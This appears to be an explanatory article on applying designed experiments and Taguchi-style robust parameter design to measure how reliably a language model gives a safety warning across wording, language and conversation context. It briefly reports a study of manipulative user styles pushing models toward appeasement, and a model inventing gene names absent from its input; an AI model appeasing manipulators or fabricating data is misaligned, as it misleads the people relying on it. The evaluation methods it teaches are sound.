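# Designed experiments for measuring how robust a model's behaviour is to deployment conditions

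## What are control factors and noise factors when the system is a language model?

In a designed experiment, the experimenter changes chosen conditions according to a plan and measures how the changes affect a result. Engineers use such experiments to find out why a product that works in the laboratory fails when customers use it. A language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, raises a similar problem. Its developer can test it at length before release, but afterwards cannot control how people phrase their questions, which language they write in or what they wrote earlier in the conversation, and any of these can change the reply.

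Suppose that people ask an assistant whether bleach and vinegar can go into the same bucket. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and the developer wants every reply to contain a warning about it. When the question comes in formal English, the assistant nearly always gives the warning. In slangy English it often leaves the warning out, and in colloquial Portuguese it usually does. An experimenter could send the question in four versions, twenty times each, and count the warnings. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

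| Share of runs with the warning | Formal | Colloquial |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 70% |
| Portuguese | 85% | 30% |

The *response* is the measured behaviour, here the share of runs that contain the warning. A *factor* is a condition that the experimenter varies, and its *levels* are the values it takes. Here the factor "register" has the levels formal and colloquial, and "language" has the levels English and Portuguese. Each of the four combinations of levels is a *cell*. The *base item* is the underlying question about bleach and vinegar, which stays the same while its presentation changes. A serious test would use many base items, because a model's behaviour on one question about cleaning products is weak evidence of its behaviour on questions about medicines.

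Each of the twenty runs in a cell is a *replicate*. NIST's *Process Improvement*, the experiments chapter of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, defines replication as performing the same combination more than once, which allows a separate estimate of random error. A language model has random error because it usually picks each next word by a weighted draw, so the same input can produce different replies. Ten paraphrases sent once each are not ten replicates, because each is a different input.

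The *main effect* of a factor is the change in the response when the factor moves from one level to the other, averaged over the levels of the other factors. The model gives the warning in 90% of runs on average when questions are formal and 50% when they are colloquial, so the main effect of register is a drop of 40 percentage points. The main effect of language is a drop of 25 points. NIST halves these differences because it codes the levels as −1 and +1, which are two units apart. Effects from different studies can be compared directly only if the studies use the same convention.

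Register costs 25 points in English and 55 in Portuguese, so the average of 40 describes neither language. This is an *interaction*: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. With R = +1 for colloquial and L = +1 for Portuguese (−1 otherwise), the whole table fits into one equation for the response Y, in percent:

Y = 70 − 20R − 12.5L − 7.5RL

The last term is the interaction, and leaving it out of the plan can lead to wrong predictions. An experimenter who tested slang only in English, and Portuguese only in formal wording, would find drops of 25 and 10 points, add them, and expect the warning in 60% of colloquial Portuguese runs, when the true figure in the example is 30%.

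Published experiments have the same structure. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) has eight cells, from three factors with two levels each: a single question or a longer conversation, an evidence-based or an alternative treatment, and positive or negative framing of the query. Defining the levels takes more care than the arithmetic. The longer conversations in that experiment escalated from routine requests for information to safety-critical questions, so any effect they had could come from length, escalation or both.

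The choice of response variable also matters. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) varied four factors in prompts that asked a DeepSeek model for a chain of proof steps, and collected eight replies per cell. The response variable was the proof's score minus one point for every thousand tokens (word fragments) used. A long correct proof can therefore score lower than a short one with a gap, and a factor that makes the model wordier can look harmful even when it improves the mathematics.

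### Who can set the condition

A *control factor* is a condition that the person using the results can fix in deployment. A *noise factor* is a condition that the experimenter can set in a test but nobody on the developer's side can set in deployment. "Noise" here does not mean random error. For example, slang is a noise factor for the company that runs the assistant, even though the experimenter does not apply it at random.

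An experimenter can set the levels of a condition that can't be controlled in deployment. NIST gives the example of a car's starter motor, which has to work in extreme heat and cold. The manufacturer can't control the weather, but it can stress the motor in the design laboratory and see whether, for instance, a different gauge of wire helps. *Design of a Robust Stair Climbing Compliant Modular Robot to Tackle Overhang* (2016) applies the same reasoning to a robot that has to climb stairs whose sizes its designers did not choose. With a language model this is easier still, since the experimenter only has to write the question in slang or translate it. Such an experiment can show how the assistant behaves when a question is in colloquial Portuguese, but not how often users will ask such questions.

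Some conditions cannot be controlled even during the test. For example, a provider may update a hosted model halfway through without telling anyone. NIST advises measuring such influences, if their effect is significant, and using the measurements in the analysis.

The division into control and noise factors comes from Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer and statistician who worked on the quality of manufactured goods from the 1950s onwards. *Targeted Variance Reduction* (2024) credits his 1986 book with popularising "robust parameter design", which means choosing the control settings to make the response less sensitive to the noise. An engineer using this approach changes the wire because the weather is outside their control. Similarly, in the bleach case, the company cannot stop people from writing slang, but it can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places ahead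 of every conversation, until the model still gives the warning when users write in slang.

*TEL'M* (Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac, April 2024) explicitly proposes applying designed experiments to language models. It criticises most evaluation of these models as ad hoc and often little more than anecdotal, and sets out five steps: choosing the tasks, choosing the properties of interest, choosing the metrics, designing the experiment, and running and analysing it. Its examples of factors include whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, how long and complex the prompt is, and which distribution the prompts come from. It does not sort these factors by who can set them. Its worked example uses small models that had to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, which is also far removed from any assistant.

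The paper's sample-size formula is still useful. To estimate any rate to within ε with confidence 1 − α, N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²) independent runs are enough. For a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, 185 runs are enough. (The paper prints 738, which is the figure for 5 points.) At the same confidence, this conservative bound guarantees each rate in the bleach table, with its twenty runs per cell, only to within about 30 points.

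More recent work separates the operator's text from the user's. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses one system-level factor, an instruction that favours either truth or appeasement, with four manipulative styles in the user's message: directive control, personal derogation, conditional approval and denial of reality. Each style is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 prompt conditions on the same set of tasks.

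Whether the system prompt in such an experiment is a control factor depends on who will act on the results. A company that deploys the model writes its own system prompt, so for the company the prompt is a control factor and the user's style is a noise factor. If the appeasing instruction turns out badly, the company can avoid it and ignore that half of the data. The laboratory that trained the model sells access to many companies that write their own system prompts, and some of them will want an agreeable assistant. The system prompt is therefore a noise factor for the laboratory. The bad half of the data applies to some of its customers, so the laboratory has to fix the problem through training. For the user, wording is the control factor because it is the one thing they can choose, and the system prompt is a noise factor that they usually cannot see.

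Experimenters can treat a condition as a noise factor even when someone is able to set it. The DeepSeek experiment varied the prompt's length and the precision of its persona. The prompt's writer could fix both, but *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* treats them as context whose influence should be kept separate from the effects of interest. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it says who has to cope with the noise factors.

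Factors are also either fixed or random, depending on how far the conclusion reaches. With a *fixed factor*, the conclusion covers only the levels tested. Language is fixed if the company serves customers in English and Portuguese and draws no conclusion about any other language. With a *random factor*, the tested levels are a sample from a larger population. Phrasing is usually random, since the experimenter writes ten colloquial versions of a question and users will write thousands of others. An analysis that treats phrasing as fixed overstates how certain the result is for untested phrasings. Either kind of factor can be a control factor or a noise factor. Language, in this example, is a fixed noise factor.

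### Stability, robustness and correctness

In everyday use, "reliability" can mean that an assistant gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, that it gives the same answer when the wording, language or context changes, or that its answer is right. Definitions in the research literature do not always separate these properties. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, requires a robust model to produce consistent results or lose less performance when its input is perturbed. But a model can be perfectly consistent and still perform badly. For example, an assistant that never mentions chlorine gas, in any language or register, is consistent but endangers everyone who asks.

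Cybenko and colleagues give a reason for measuring the properties separately. They call accuracy a "simple" property because an evaluator can score each reply by itself and average the scores. Sensitivity to small changes in the prompt is a "compound" property, which an evaluator can measure only by comparing replies to several variants of the same prompt.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, measured all of this on a task with a computable answer. Three models received a table of gene statistics derived from lung-cancer patients' tumour and lymph-node samples, and had to pick out genes by a stated rule. The rule refers only to the table, so an ordinary program can apply it and produce a reference list. The table's main column was the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the genes selected at a given cut-off. Each model received each prompt ten times.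 Riasat compared lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common.

| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt (top 20 borderline genes) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's list against the reference (FDR above 0.05, up to 0.10) | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
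| Lists under two differently worded ranking prompts | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Gene names absent from the input table, per run | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The perfect scores in the first row are mostly a product of the temperature setting. Riasat ran the models at temperature 0, where a model takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random, so ten runs provide hardly more information than one.

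The second row is the best evidence that stable answers can be wrong, because the task only requires a simple filter, which returns the 35 genes in the table that fell in the range. Gemini's score, and a second measure showing that either its list or the reference list wholly contained the other, are consistent with a list of about 125 genes that includes all 35. Claude's list shared no gene with the reference. At the stricter threshold, an FDR of 0.05 or less, no gene in the table qualified, so the right answer was an empty list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored 1.00 and Claude scored 0.00, presumably because Claude named some genes. The invented gene names in the last row also recurred across runs, so a repeatability check would not have caught them.

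The ranking tasks are weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 agreed with the reference on only five of the 20 most promising borderline genes, but the reference ranked genes by statistical significance alone, while the prompt also included effect size as a criterion. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference in criteria. All of these figures come from one dataset, so they cannot rank the three models in general, but a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the idea that a stable answer must be correct.

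The comparison of wordings in the third row has a more serious flaw. The model was instructed to balance effect size and significance in one prompt, and to rank primarily by effect size and use significance only for ties in the other. Riasat describes the two prompts as semantically similar and concedes that the instructed criteria may have shifted. But an experiment on wording has to keep the right answer the same, and a model that follows instructions ought to return different lists for these two prompts. Gemini replaced 17 of its 20 genes and Claude replaced none, and the index alone does not show which did better.

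## How does an experiment with control and noise factors measure robustness?

An average over all test conditions can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one system prompt produces the chlorine warning in 70% of runs in every language, and another produces it in 95% of runs in English and 45% in Portuguese. Both average 70%, but people who write in Portuguese are much safer with the first prompt. Robust parameter design therefore considers both the average and the *transmitted variance*, which is the variance that the noise factors cause in the response at a given control setting. The engineer looks for a control setting with a good average and a small transmitted variance.

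The experiment starts from a *crossed array*, in which every chosen control setting runs under every chosen noise setting. For example, two system prompts and eight combinations of wording, language and conversation length make sixteen cells. The order of the runs should be random, because an experimenter who finishes all the runs of one prompt before starting the other cannot separate the effect of the prompt from anything else that changed in the meantime, such as an update to the hosted model. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, a companion to a statistics textbook, says it is highly likely that many engineers ran crossed arrays in such blocks and then perhaps analysed them incorrectly.

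### The response model

The next step is to fit an equation for the response that contains the control factors, the noise factors and their interactions. Georgia Tech's *Unit 8*, the notes on robust parameter design from Jeff Wu's course, uses a small example, which looks like this with Latin letters for the coefficients:

y = μ + a·x₁ + b·z + g·x₂·z + e

Here x₁ and x₂ are control factors, z is a noise factor and e is random error. Both b and g multiply z, so the equation can be rearranged:

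y = μ + a·x₁ + (b + g·x₂)·z + e

The effect of the noise is (b + g·x₂)z, and its size depends on x₂. If z averages zero and varies independently of e, then at any given control setting

mean of y = μ + a·x₁

variance of y = (b + g·x₂)²·σ²_z + σ²_e

The first term of the variance is the transmitted variance, which an engineer can shrink by choosing x₂ so that b + g·x₂ is close to zero. The factor x₁ appears only in the mean, so the engineer can then use it to adjust the mean without changing the variance.

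If g is zero, no choice of x₂ reduces the effect of the noise factor. ReliaSoft's *Robust Parameter Design*, a software vendor's manual, explains this with a chemical process whose yield depends on reaction time, a control factor, and ambient temperature, a noise factor. If the two don't interact, a change in temperature changes the yield by the same amount at every reaction time. An interaction plot, with the noise factor on the horizontal axis and one line for each control setting, then shows parallel lines. If they do interact, one line is flatter than the other, and its control setting is more robust.

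The only other way to reduce the transmitted variance is to reduce σ²_z, the variance of the noise itself. According to Georgia Tech, this can work but is often expensive, while changing a control setting is cheaper and easier. For example, a company could make its assistant more consistent by accepting questions only in formal English, but it would lose the users who write differently.

With several noise factors, each one contributes a term equal to the squared slope of the response with respect to that factor, at the chosen control setting, multiplied by the factor's variance. *Observational Data-Driven Modeling and Optimization of Manufacturing Processes* (Sadati, Chinnam and Zafar Nezhad, 2017) gives the general form, which is the sum of these terms. The simple sum holds if the noise factors vary independently. If Swahili speakers also tended to have longer conversations, the formula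 would need another term for that correlation.

### The layer-growth experiment

Georgia Tech applies the method to data from AT&T, where engineers wanted to grow a layer with a uniform thickness of about 14.5 micrometres on semiconductor wafers. The engineers could set eight control factors, including the deposition time, the position of a nozzle and how the wafer holder rotated. The two noise factors were whether a wafer sat at the top or bottom of the holder and which of four facets it sat on. A full batch fills all of these positions, so a manufacturer can't use only some of them.

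Eight control factors with two levels each have 256 combinations, of which the engineers ran sixteen. They measured the thickness in all eight positions for each of the sixteen, which gave 128 observations. The raw data already show the main result, which is that the nozzle position affects the difference in thickness between the top and bottom wafers. At one setting with the nozzle in position 2, the wafers at the bottom averaged 14.24 micrometres and those at the top 15.35. At one setting with the nozzle in position 6, the averages were 14.11 and 14.18.

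To decide which effects to keep, the notes use half-normal plots, which sort the estimated effects by size so that those too large to be chance stand apart from the rest. The fitted equation is

ŷ = 14.352 + 0.402·x_D + 0.087·x_H + 0.330·x_L − 0.090·x_Ml − 0.239·x_H·x_L − 0.083·x_C·x_Ml − 0.082·x_A·x_H·x_Mq

D is deposition time, H is nozzle position, C is deposition temperature, A is the rotation method and L is the location. Ml compares facets 1 and 2 with facets 3 and 4, and Mq compares the outer facets, 1 and 4, with the inner facets, 2 and 3. Every variable takes the value −1 or +1.

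Collecting the terms that contain L gives a location slope of 0.330 − 0.239·x_H. With the nozzle in position 2 (x_H = −1) the slope is 0.569, and in position 6 (x_H = +1) it is 0.091. Bottom and top are two coded units apart, so the predicted gap between them falls from 1.14 to 0.18 micrometres. If L, Ml and Mq vary independently and take each value half of the time, the transmitted variance is

constant − 0.158·x_H + 0.015·x_C

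The nozzle position therefore matters about ten times as much as the temperature.

Georgia Tech recommends moving the nozzle to position 6, changing the rotation from oscillating to continuous and setting the temperature to its "−" level (1210°C in one place in the notes and 1220°C in another). It estimates that these changes reduce the standard deviation by 37%, though the slide uses the term "standard variation" and does not show the calculation. Using the fitted slopes alone gives a much larger reduction of about 80%, from 0.60 to 0.12 micrometres. The slopes cover only the variation that the equation explains, so 80% is optimistic for real wafers.

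The rotation method is among the recommendations but not in the variance formula. In the fitted equation, changing A only reverses the sign of the last term. The facets that had the thicker layer now have the thinner one, and the spread is the same. But the notes also contain a separate analysis, which computes the variance across the eight positions at each control setting and models its logarithm:

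ln s² = −1.822 + 0.619·x_A − 0.982·x_H

According to this equation, continuous rotation divides the variance by about 3.4. The raw data also show less variation under continuous rotation. Within one location, the thickest and thinnest of the four facets differed by 0.22 micrometres on average under continuous rotation and by 0.96 under oscillating rotation. But under oscillating rotation, different facets were thick at different settings, so a response model with a few terms could not capture the pattern.

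A language model could behave in the same way. Under some system prompt, the warning rate might vary widely between paraphrases, with no style of wording consistently worse than the others. An analyst who fitted only slopes for register and language would then report a small transmitted variance for that prompt, even though the model's behaviour under it is erratic.

After reducing the spread, the engineer has to bring the average to the target. In the layer-growth data, the engineer can do this by adjusting the deposition time, which changes the average thickness without a significant effect on the spread. Setting the predicted average, 14.352 + 0.402·x_D, equal to the target of 14.5 gives x_D = 0.368, which is somewhat longer than the midpoint of the two tested times.

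Reducing the spread first and then adjusting the average does not always work. Georgia Tech's notes describe a second experiment, on leaf springs with a target height of 8 inches. The heating time that gave the least spread also lowered the springs. To get back to 8 inches, the engineers would have had to set two other factors at 2.78 coded units, far outside the tested range of −1 to +1. The notes suggest the longer heating time instead, which increases the spread but raises the predicted height from 7.71 to 7.89 inches. When the aim is to make the response as large as possible, as with a safety warning, the notes reverse the order and set the average first, since that is usually the harder part.

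### An invented comparison of two system prompts

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to choose between system prompt A (x = −1) and system prompt B (x = +1), and the response y is the probability that a reply contains a required warning. The three noise factors are colloquial instead of formal wording (z₁), Swahili instead of English (z₂), and a late instead of an early turn in a long conversation (z₃). Suppose the true response is

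y = 0.70 + 0.02x − 0.06z₁ − 0.10z₂ − 0.04z₃ + 0.08x·z₂

The equation gives a probability for each of the sixteen cells:

| Noise setting | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| English, formal, early | 96% | 84% |
| English, formal, late | 88% | 76% |
| English, colloquial, early | 84% | 72% |
| English, colloquial, late | 76% | 64% |
| Swahili, formal, early | 60% | 80% |
| Swahili, formal, late | 52% | 72% |
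| Swahili, colloquial, early | 48% | 68% |
| Swahili, colloquial, late | 40% | 60% |

Wording and conversation length have the same slopes under both prompts, −0.06 and −0.04. The slope for language is −0.10 + 0.08x, which is −0.18 under A and −0.02 under B. If the noise factors are independent and each level occurs half of the time, every z has a variance of 1, and the transmitted variance is the sum of the squared slopes:

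- A: 0.06² + 0.18² + 0.04² = 0.0376, a standard deviation of 0.194
- B: 0.06² + 0.02² + 0.04² = 0.0056, a standard deviation of 0.075

Prompt B has a higher mean than A (0.72 versus 0.68) and is much less sensitive to the noise. Without the interaction, both prompts would have a language slope of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.123. Switching from A to B would then gain four points in every condition but would not make the assistant more robust.

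The formula suggests that the language effect would vanish at x = 1.25. For a nozzle or a temperature, an engineer could try a setting a little beyond the tested range. A system prompt has no such scale, so x = 1.25 doesn't correspond to any particular prompt. The company can instead look at how B differs from A, write new prompts that go further in the same direction, and test them as additional levels of the factor.

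The two standard deviations don't show that B is more even partly because it is worse in English. In the table, every English cell is 12 points lower under B than under A, while every Swahili cell is 20 points higher. The calculation assumed that half of all questions come in Swahili, so whether B is the better choice for this company depends on the share of Swahili questions its users actually ask.

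### What changes when the response is yes or no

A thickness can take any value, but a single reply either contains the warning or does not. If the analyst scores a reply as 1 or 0 and the probability of a warning is p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). Because this variance depends only on p, the spread of the raw scores does not measure robustness. Pooled over all of A's cells, the scores have a mean of 0.68 and a variance of 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218. For B the variance is 0.202. The prompts look almost equally variable, although A's transmitted variance is nearly seven times B's. To see the difference, the analyst has to compute a warning rate for each cell and compare the rates.

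The observed rates are subject to sampling error. In a cell with n runs and a true rate of p, the observed rate has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. Averaged over B's eight cells, p(1 − p) is 0.196, so with 20 runs a cell the sampling variance is about 0.0098, which is larger than B's true transmitted variance of 0.0056. The observed rates would therefore have an expected variance of 0.0154 around B's true mean, giving a standard deviation of 0.124 instead of 0.075. For A, sampling adds 0.0090 to the variance and raises the standard deviation from 0.194 to 0.216. Because B's standard deviation increases by a much larger proportion than A's, an analyst who ignores sampling error will underestimate how much more robust B is.

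One remedy is to estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. For a cell with n runs and observed rate p̂, the estimate is p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), which the analyst averages over the cells. The corrected variance is still rough and can be negative, in which case the data contain no clear sign of transmitted variance. More runs also reduce the sampling variance. With 200 runs per cell, sampling would add only about 0.001 to the variance for B, but the experiment would need 3,200 runs instead of 320.

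Fitting the response model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because squaring an estimated slope also squares its error. With 20 runs a cell, each of B's slopes has a standard error of about 0.035. B's true language slope is only −0.02, so the experiment can't distinguish it from zero. The sum of the three squared slopes would be about 0.0037 too high on average. The interaction is much easier to detect. Its true value is 0.08, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.024 because all sixteen cells contribute to it. The company could therefore be fairly confident that B is less sensitive to language than A, but it would know little about how sensitive B still is.

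Analysts also have to choose a scale for the response, and the choice affects which interactions exist. They usually model yes/no responses in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a straight line fitted to probabilities can run above 1 or below 0. Under prompt A, in an early turn, colloquial wording lowers the warning rate from 96% to 84% in English and from 60% to 48% in Swahili. Both are drops of 12 points, so wording and language do not interact in probabilities. They interact substantially in log-odds, because the odds fall by a factor of 4.6 in English (from 24 to 5.25) and 1.6 in Swahili (from 1.5 to 0.92).

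The reverse happens near 100%. Suppose the warning rate is 80% in English and 50% in Swahili, and a new prompt multiplies the odds by 20 in both languages. The rates rise to 98.8% and 95.2%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to less than 4. The new prompt has reduced the transmitted variance without any control-by-noise interaction in log-odds. The rule that robust design needs such an interaction therefore holds only on the scale used to measure the variance. The gap shrinks because the curve from log-odds to probability is steepest at one half and flat near 0 and 1. Georgia Tech describes the same opportunity in engineering, where variation in a design variable has less effect once the curve relating it to the response flattens out.

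The probability scale is better for estimating how many users will get the warning, while log-odds are better for finding out whether a prompt fixed a problem specific to Swahili or made warnings more common everywhere. Log-odds also show differences near the ceiling more clearly. Rates of 99% and 99.9% are less than one percentage point apart, but omissions are ten times as common at 99%. The central finding of the invented example, that the languages differ less under B than under A, holds on both scales. Averaged over wording and turn, the warning rates are 86% in English and 50% in Swahili under A, and 74% and 70% under B. The odds of a warning are therefore 6.1 times as high in English as in Swahili under A, but only 1.2 times as high under B.

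### Taguchi's signal-to-noise ratio and its critics

Taguchi did not analyse the mean and the transmitted variance separately. He reduced the results at each control setting to a single number, the *signal-to-noise ratio*, and chose the setting with the highest ratio. If ȳ is the mean and s the standard deviation across the noise settings, the ratio for a response with a fixed target, such as a thickness, is

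SN = 10·log₁₀(ȳ²/s²)

The signal-to-noise ratio is −10·log₁₀ of the average of 1/y² when the response y should be as large as possible, and −10·log₁₀ of the average of y² when it should be as small as possible.

Statisticians largely welcomed Taguchi's aims but objected to this measure. Box, in *The Scientific Context of Quality Improvement*, calls the target version "unnecessarily complicated and too restrictive". Using it amounts to analysing the standard deviation of the logarithm of the data. This is right when the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, because taking the logarithm then makes the standard deviation independent of the mean. But some data need no transformation, and others need a square root or a reciprocal. Warning rates do not fit the assumption either, because their sampling variance is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

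The target version has a further defect for rates, because which prompt gets the higher ratio can depend on whether the analyst counts warnings or missing warnings. In an invented example, the warning rate averages 90% with a standard deviation of 9 points under prompt P, and 50% with a standard deviation of 6 points under prompt Q. P has the higher ratio, 20.0 decibels against 18.4. If the analyst counts missing warnings in the same data, the averages become 10% and 50%, the standard deviations stay the same, and Q has the higher ratio, 18.4 decibels against 0.9.

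The ratios for responses that should be large or small mix the level of the response with its spread, because, as *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* shows, the average of y² equals ȳ² plus a multiple of s². Under prompt A the larger-is-better ratio is −4.5 decibels. A prompt with a warning rate of 59.5% in every cell would have the same ratio, even though its average and spread both differ from prompt A's. This ratio is also very sensitive to values near zero. If none of the 20 replies in a single cell contains the warning, 1/y² is infinite for that cell and the ratio has no finite value, regardless of the other cells.

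Byrne and Taguchi's experiment on car parts shows the mixing in real data. They wanted to maximise the force needed to pull a connector off a nylon tube, and tested nine control settings under eight noise settings, 72 tests in all. In the results that *Chapter 12* reprints, ranking the control settings by signal-to-noise ratio gives the same order as ranking them by average force, except that two nearly tied settings change places. So the ratio added almost no information about robustness. In a follow-up, they chose a combination that was not among the original nine and tested it five times, but with all three noise factors at their low levels. Such a test can confirm that the connector holds well under those conditions, but not that it holds equally well when the humidity or temperature changes.

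The ratio also does not match Taguchi's own goal, as León, Shoemaker and Kackar pointed out in *Performance Measures Independent of Adjustment* (1987). He said he aimed to minimise the average quadratic loss, the squared distance of the response from its target, but in practice he maximised signal-to-noise ratios. A published discussion of the paper supports their point that the two lead to the same setting only under certain assumptions about the loss and the process. The dispute was prominent enough that the statistics journal *Technometrics* published a 35-page panel discussion, *Taguchi's parameter design* (Nair, Abraham and colleagues, 1992), with Box and several other well-known statisticians among the contributors.

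Taguchi's defenders have a serious argument for combining mean and spread. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, show that the expected quadratic loss is proportional to

σ² + (μ − m)²

where m is the target. Both parts cost the customer something. In their worked example, two suppliers sell cables that all meet the minimum strength. The second supplier's cables vary more but are stronger on average, and the estimated loss is $2,701 a cable against $3,855 for the first supplier. A buyer who looked only at the variance would choose the worse cables.

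The same calculation favours B in the invented example. With a target of 100%, the loss is 0.0376 + 0.32² = 0.140 for A and 0.0056 + 0.28² = 0.084 for B. Most of each total comes from the distance to the target. The quadratic form is also a choice. If every missing warning does the same harm, the expected harm for a known mix of users depends only on the average rate, not on the spread. The spread matters when the company does not know the mix, or thinks it worse for omissions to fall mostly on one group than for everyone to share them.

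Taguchi's defenders also argue that his methods work in practice. Maghsoodloo and colleagues credit him with making designed experiments easier for engineers, who could use his ready-made plans instead of constructing their own. *Chapter 12* accepts that many companies reported successes but attributes them mostly to the underlying factorial design. Most came from industries that had relied on best guesses or on changing one factor at a time. A factorial experiment often improves on these approaches even with an inefficient analysis, so the successes don't show that the signal-to-noise ratio was the reason.

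The ratio does no harm in some cases. In the layer-growth experiment, it leads to much the same conclusions as the analysis of the variance, because the average thickness hardly differed between settings while the variance differed enormously. For more complex systems, Wu (1996) found a related "dynamic" version of the ratio appropriate for certain measurement systems. But warning rates can differ greatly between system prompts in both average and spread, and a single ratio is hardest to interpret when both differ.

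Critics of the ratio recommend two alternatives. The first is to fit one equation for the mean and another for the logarithm of the variance, as in the analysis that revealed the effect of rotation. Each control setting supplies only one variance, so this method needs a fair number of settings, and an experiment with two system prompts has only two. The second is to fit a single model of the response and derive both the mean and the transmitted variance from it. This method uses every cell and shows which noise factor causes the variation, so the company learns that prompt A has a problem with Swahili, not merely that its results are uneven.

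A useful check on a response model is to compare the variance its fitted slopes predict with the variance of the observed cell rates, after subtracting sampling error from both. If the observed variance is clearly larger, the noise factors affect the warning in ways the equation omits, and the predicted variance will make the prompt look more robust than it is.

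## How are phrasing, language and context made into factors?

In the invented example, z₁ = +1 stood for colloquial wording. A real experiment needs actual texts, and a colloquial text usually differs from its formal counterpart in more than register. It may be shorter, leave out a detail or sound more worried, and the estimated effect of register then includes the effects of these differences.

### The invariance requirement

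Under the *invariance requirement*, a condition can serve as a noise factor in a robustness test only if the correct behaviour is the same at every level. A typing error usually meets this requirement, because someone who writes "bleech" needs the same warning as someone who spells the word correctly. A patient's age does not meet it, because the right dose or diagnosis can depend on age.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) tested both changes that should affect a model's answer and changes that should not. They described a patient to a model, asked for advice on cardiovascular disease under the guidelines of NICE, the English health-guidance body, and then altered part of the description. Changing the patient's name should not affect the advice, but changing the cholesterol level or diabetes diagnosis should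 if it moves the patient into another risk group. Without the cholesterol and diabetes changes, a model that gave every patient identical advice would look perfectly robust.

Whether a factor meets the requirement also depends on what the experimenter measures. If a ten-year-old and a chemist ask about bleach and vinegar, both replies should include the warning but use different vocabulary. The user's age is a legitimate noise factor if the experimenter counts warnings, but not if they measure how similar the whole replies are.

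### Phrasing

Another language model can generate paraphrases quickly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write twelve templates, which are fixed wordings with a slot for the question. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested reply format. Comparing such templates can show that wording matters, but not which feature of it matters. In the mathematics benchmark, the worked examples in the prompt also changed, so they could account for a difference between templates.

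To study tone, *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) either added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety to the end of a medical exam question or rewrote the case in the first person. Adding a sentence keeps the original facts but lengthens the prompt, while a rewrite can sound more natural but may drop or change a fact.

*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) recommends testing typing errors with pairs of items, one with the error and one without. O'Brien classifies errors by their number, by the importance of the affected word, and by type, such as a phonetic spelling, a keyboard slip or an autocorrection. Even with only two error counts, her three categories of word and seven types of error give 42 versions of one question. Some of these versions may break the invariance requirement. For example, if a slip turns 5 mg into 50 mg, the model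 should respond to the 50 mg dose or ask whether the user meant it.

Someone then has to check that the versions mean the same thing. Li and colleagues automated this check for patients' questions that a language model had rewritten in neutral clinical prose. One model listed the demographics, symptoms and objective findings in the original. Another compared the rewritten version with these lists and reported any missing or new facts. This check depends on the first model recognising what counts as a fact. For example, a model told to remove emotional language could delete "I feel like I'm about to die". A sense of impending doom is a recognised symptom of a heart attack, but the check would miss the deletion if the first model had not listed the sentence as a symptom. A safer check is to show both versions to a doctor and ask whether they call for the same answer.

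### Language

An experimenter who wants the bleach question in Portuguese can translate it or ask a Portuguese speaker to write one. A translation keeps the content the same but may not sound like something a Portuguese speaker would ask. A natively written question sounds natural but may include different details, so a difference from the English results may come from the content rather than the language. An experiment can include both versions. If the model gives the warning in 60% of runs with translated questions and 80% with native ones, the translations have made the model look less safe in Portuguese than it is.

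Translators also have to choose a dialect. Household bleach is *água sanitária* in Brazil and *lixívia* in Portugal, so the word they use ties the translation to one country. Many bilingual people mix languages within a message, and the levels of a factor for this mixing might be a single borrowed word or a switch halfway through. Bilingual writers should produce these texts, because a program that swaps words at random creates sentences nobody would write.

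Changing the language also changes other conditions. Models read text as tokens, and a tokeniser built mostly from English text tends to split other languages into more tokens. The same conversation then takes up more of the context window, the amount of text that the model can process at once. Cultural content changes too, such as brand names and the emergency number. An experimenter who only wants to know whether Swahili speakers get the warning can leave these causes combined, because Swahili speakers meet all of them together. A developer who wants to fix the problem needs to separate them. One test is to lengthen the English conversation to the same number of tokens as the Swahili one and see whether the warning rate falls as far as it does in Swahili.

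Poor translation comes from the experiment and not from the users. A second translator can put the question back into English without seeing the original, which reveals lost facts but not stiff phrasing, which only native speakers can judge. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that good multilingual test sets need authors who speak the languages, and that the models used to score replies have mostly learned from English data.

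### Context

When the system prompt is a factor, each level is a whole text, which raises the same problem as templates. If prompt B is longer and stricter in tone than prompt A and also includes an example, comparing them shows which prompt works better but not which of these differences is responsible.

For conversation history, the experimenter can script the earlier turns or let the conversation develop live. A script starts every run from the same point, but it contains replies that the tested model might never have given. A live conversation is more realistic because the model's own replies become part of the history, but that history then differs between runs and between models. The experimenter also needs to separate the effect of length from that of subject. If a long conversation about household chemicals lowers the warning rate, an equally long conversation about gardening can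 help show whether length alone lowers it.

Experimenters can also introduce conversation history by accident. O'Brien warns that earlier prompts left in the context window can influence later answers, so the runs are no longer independent. Each run should start in a new conversation unless history is one of the factors being tested.

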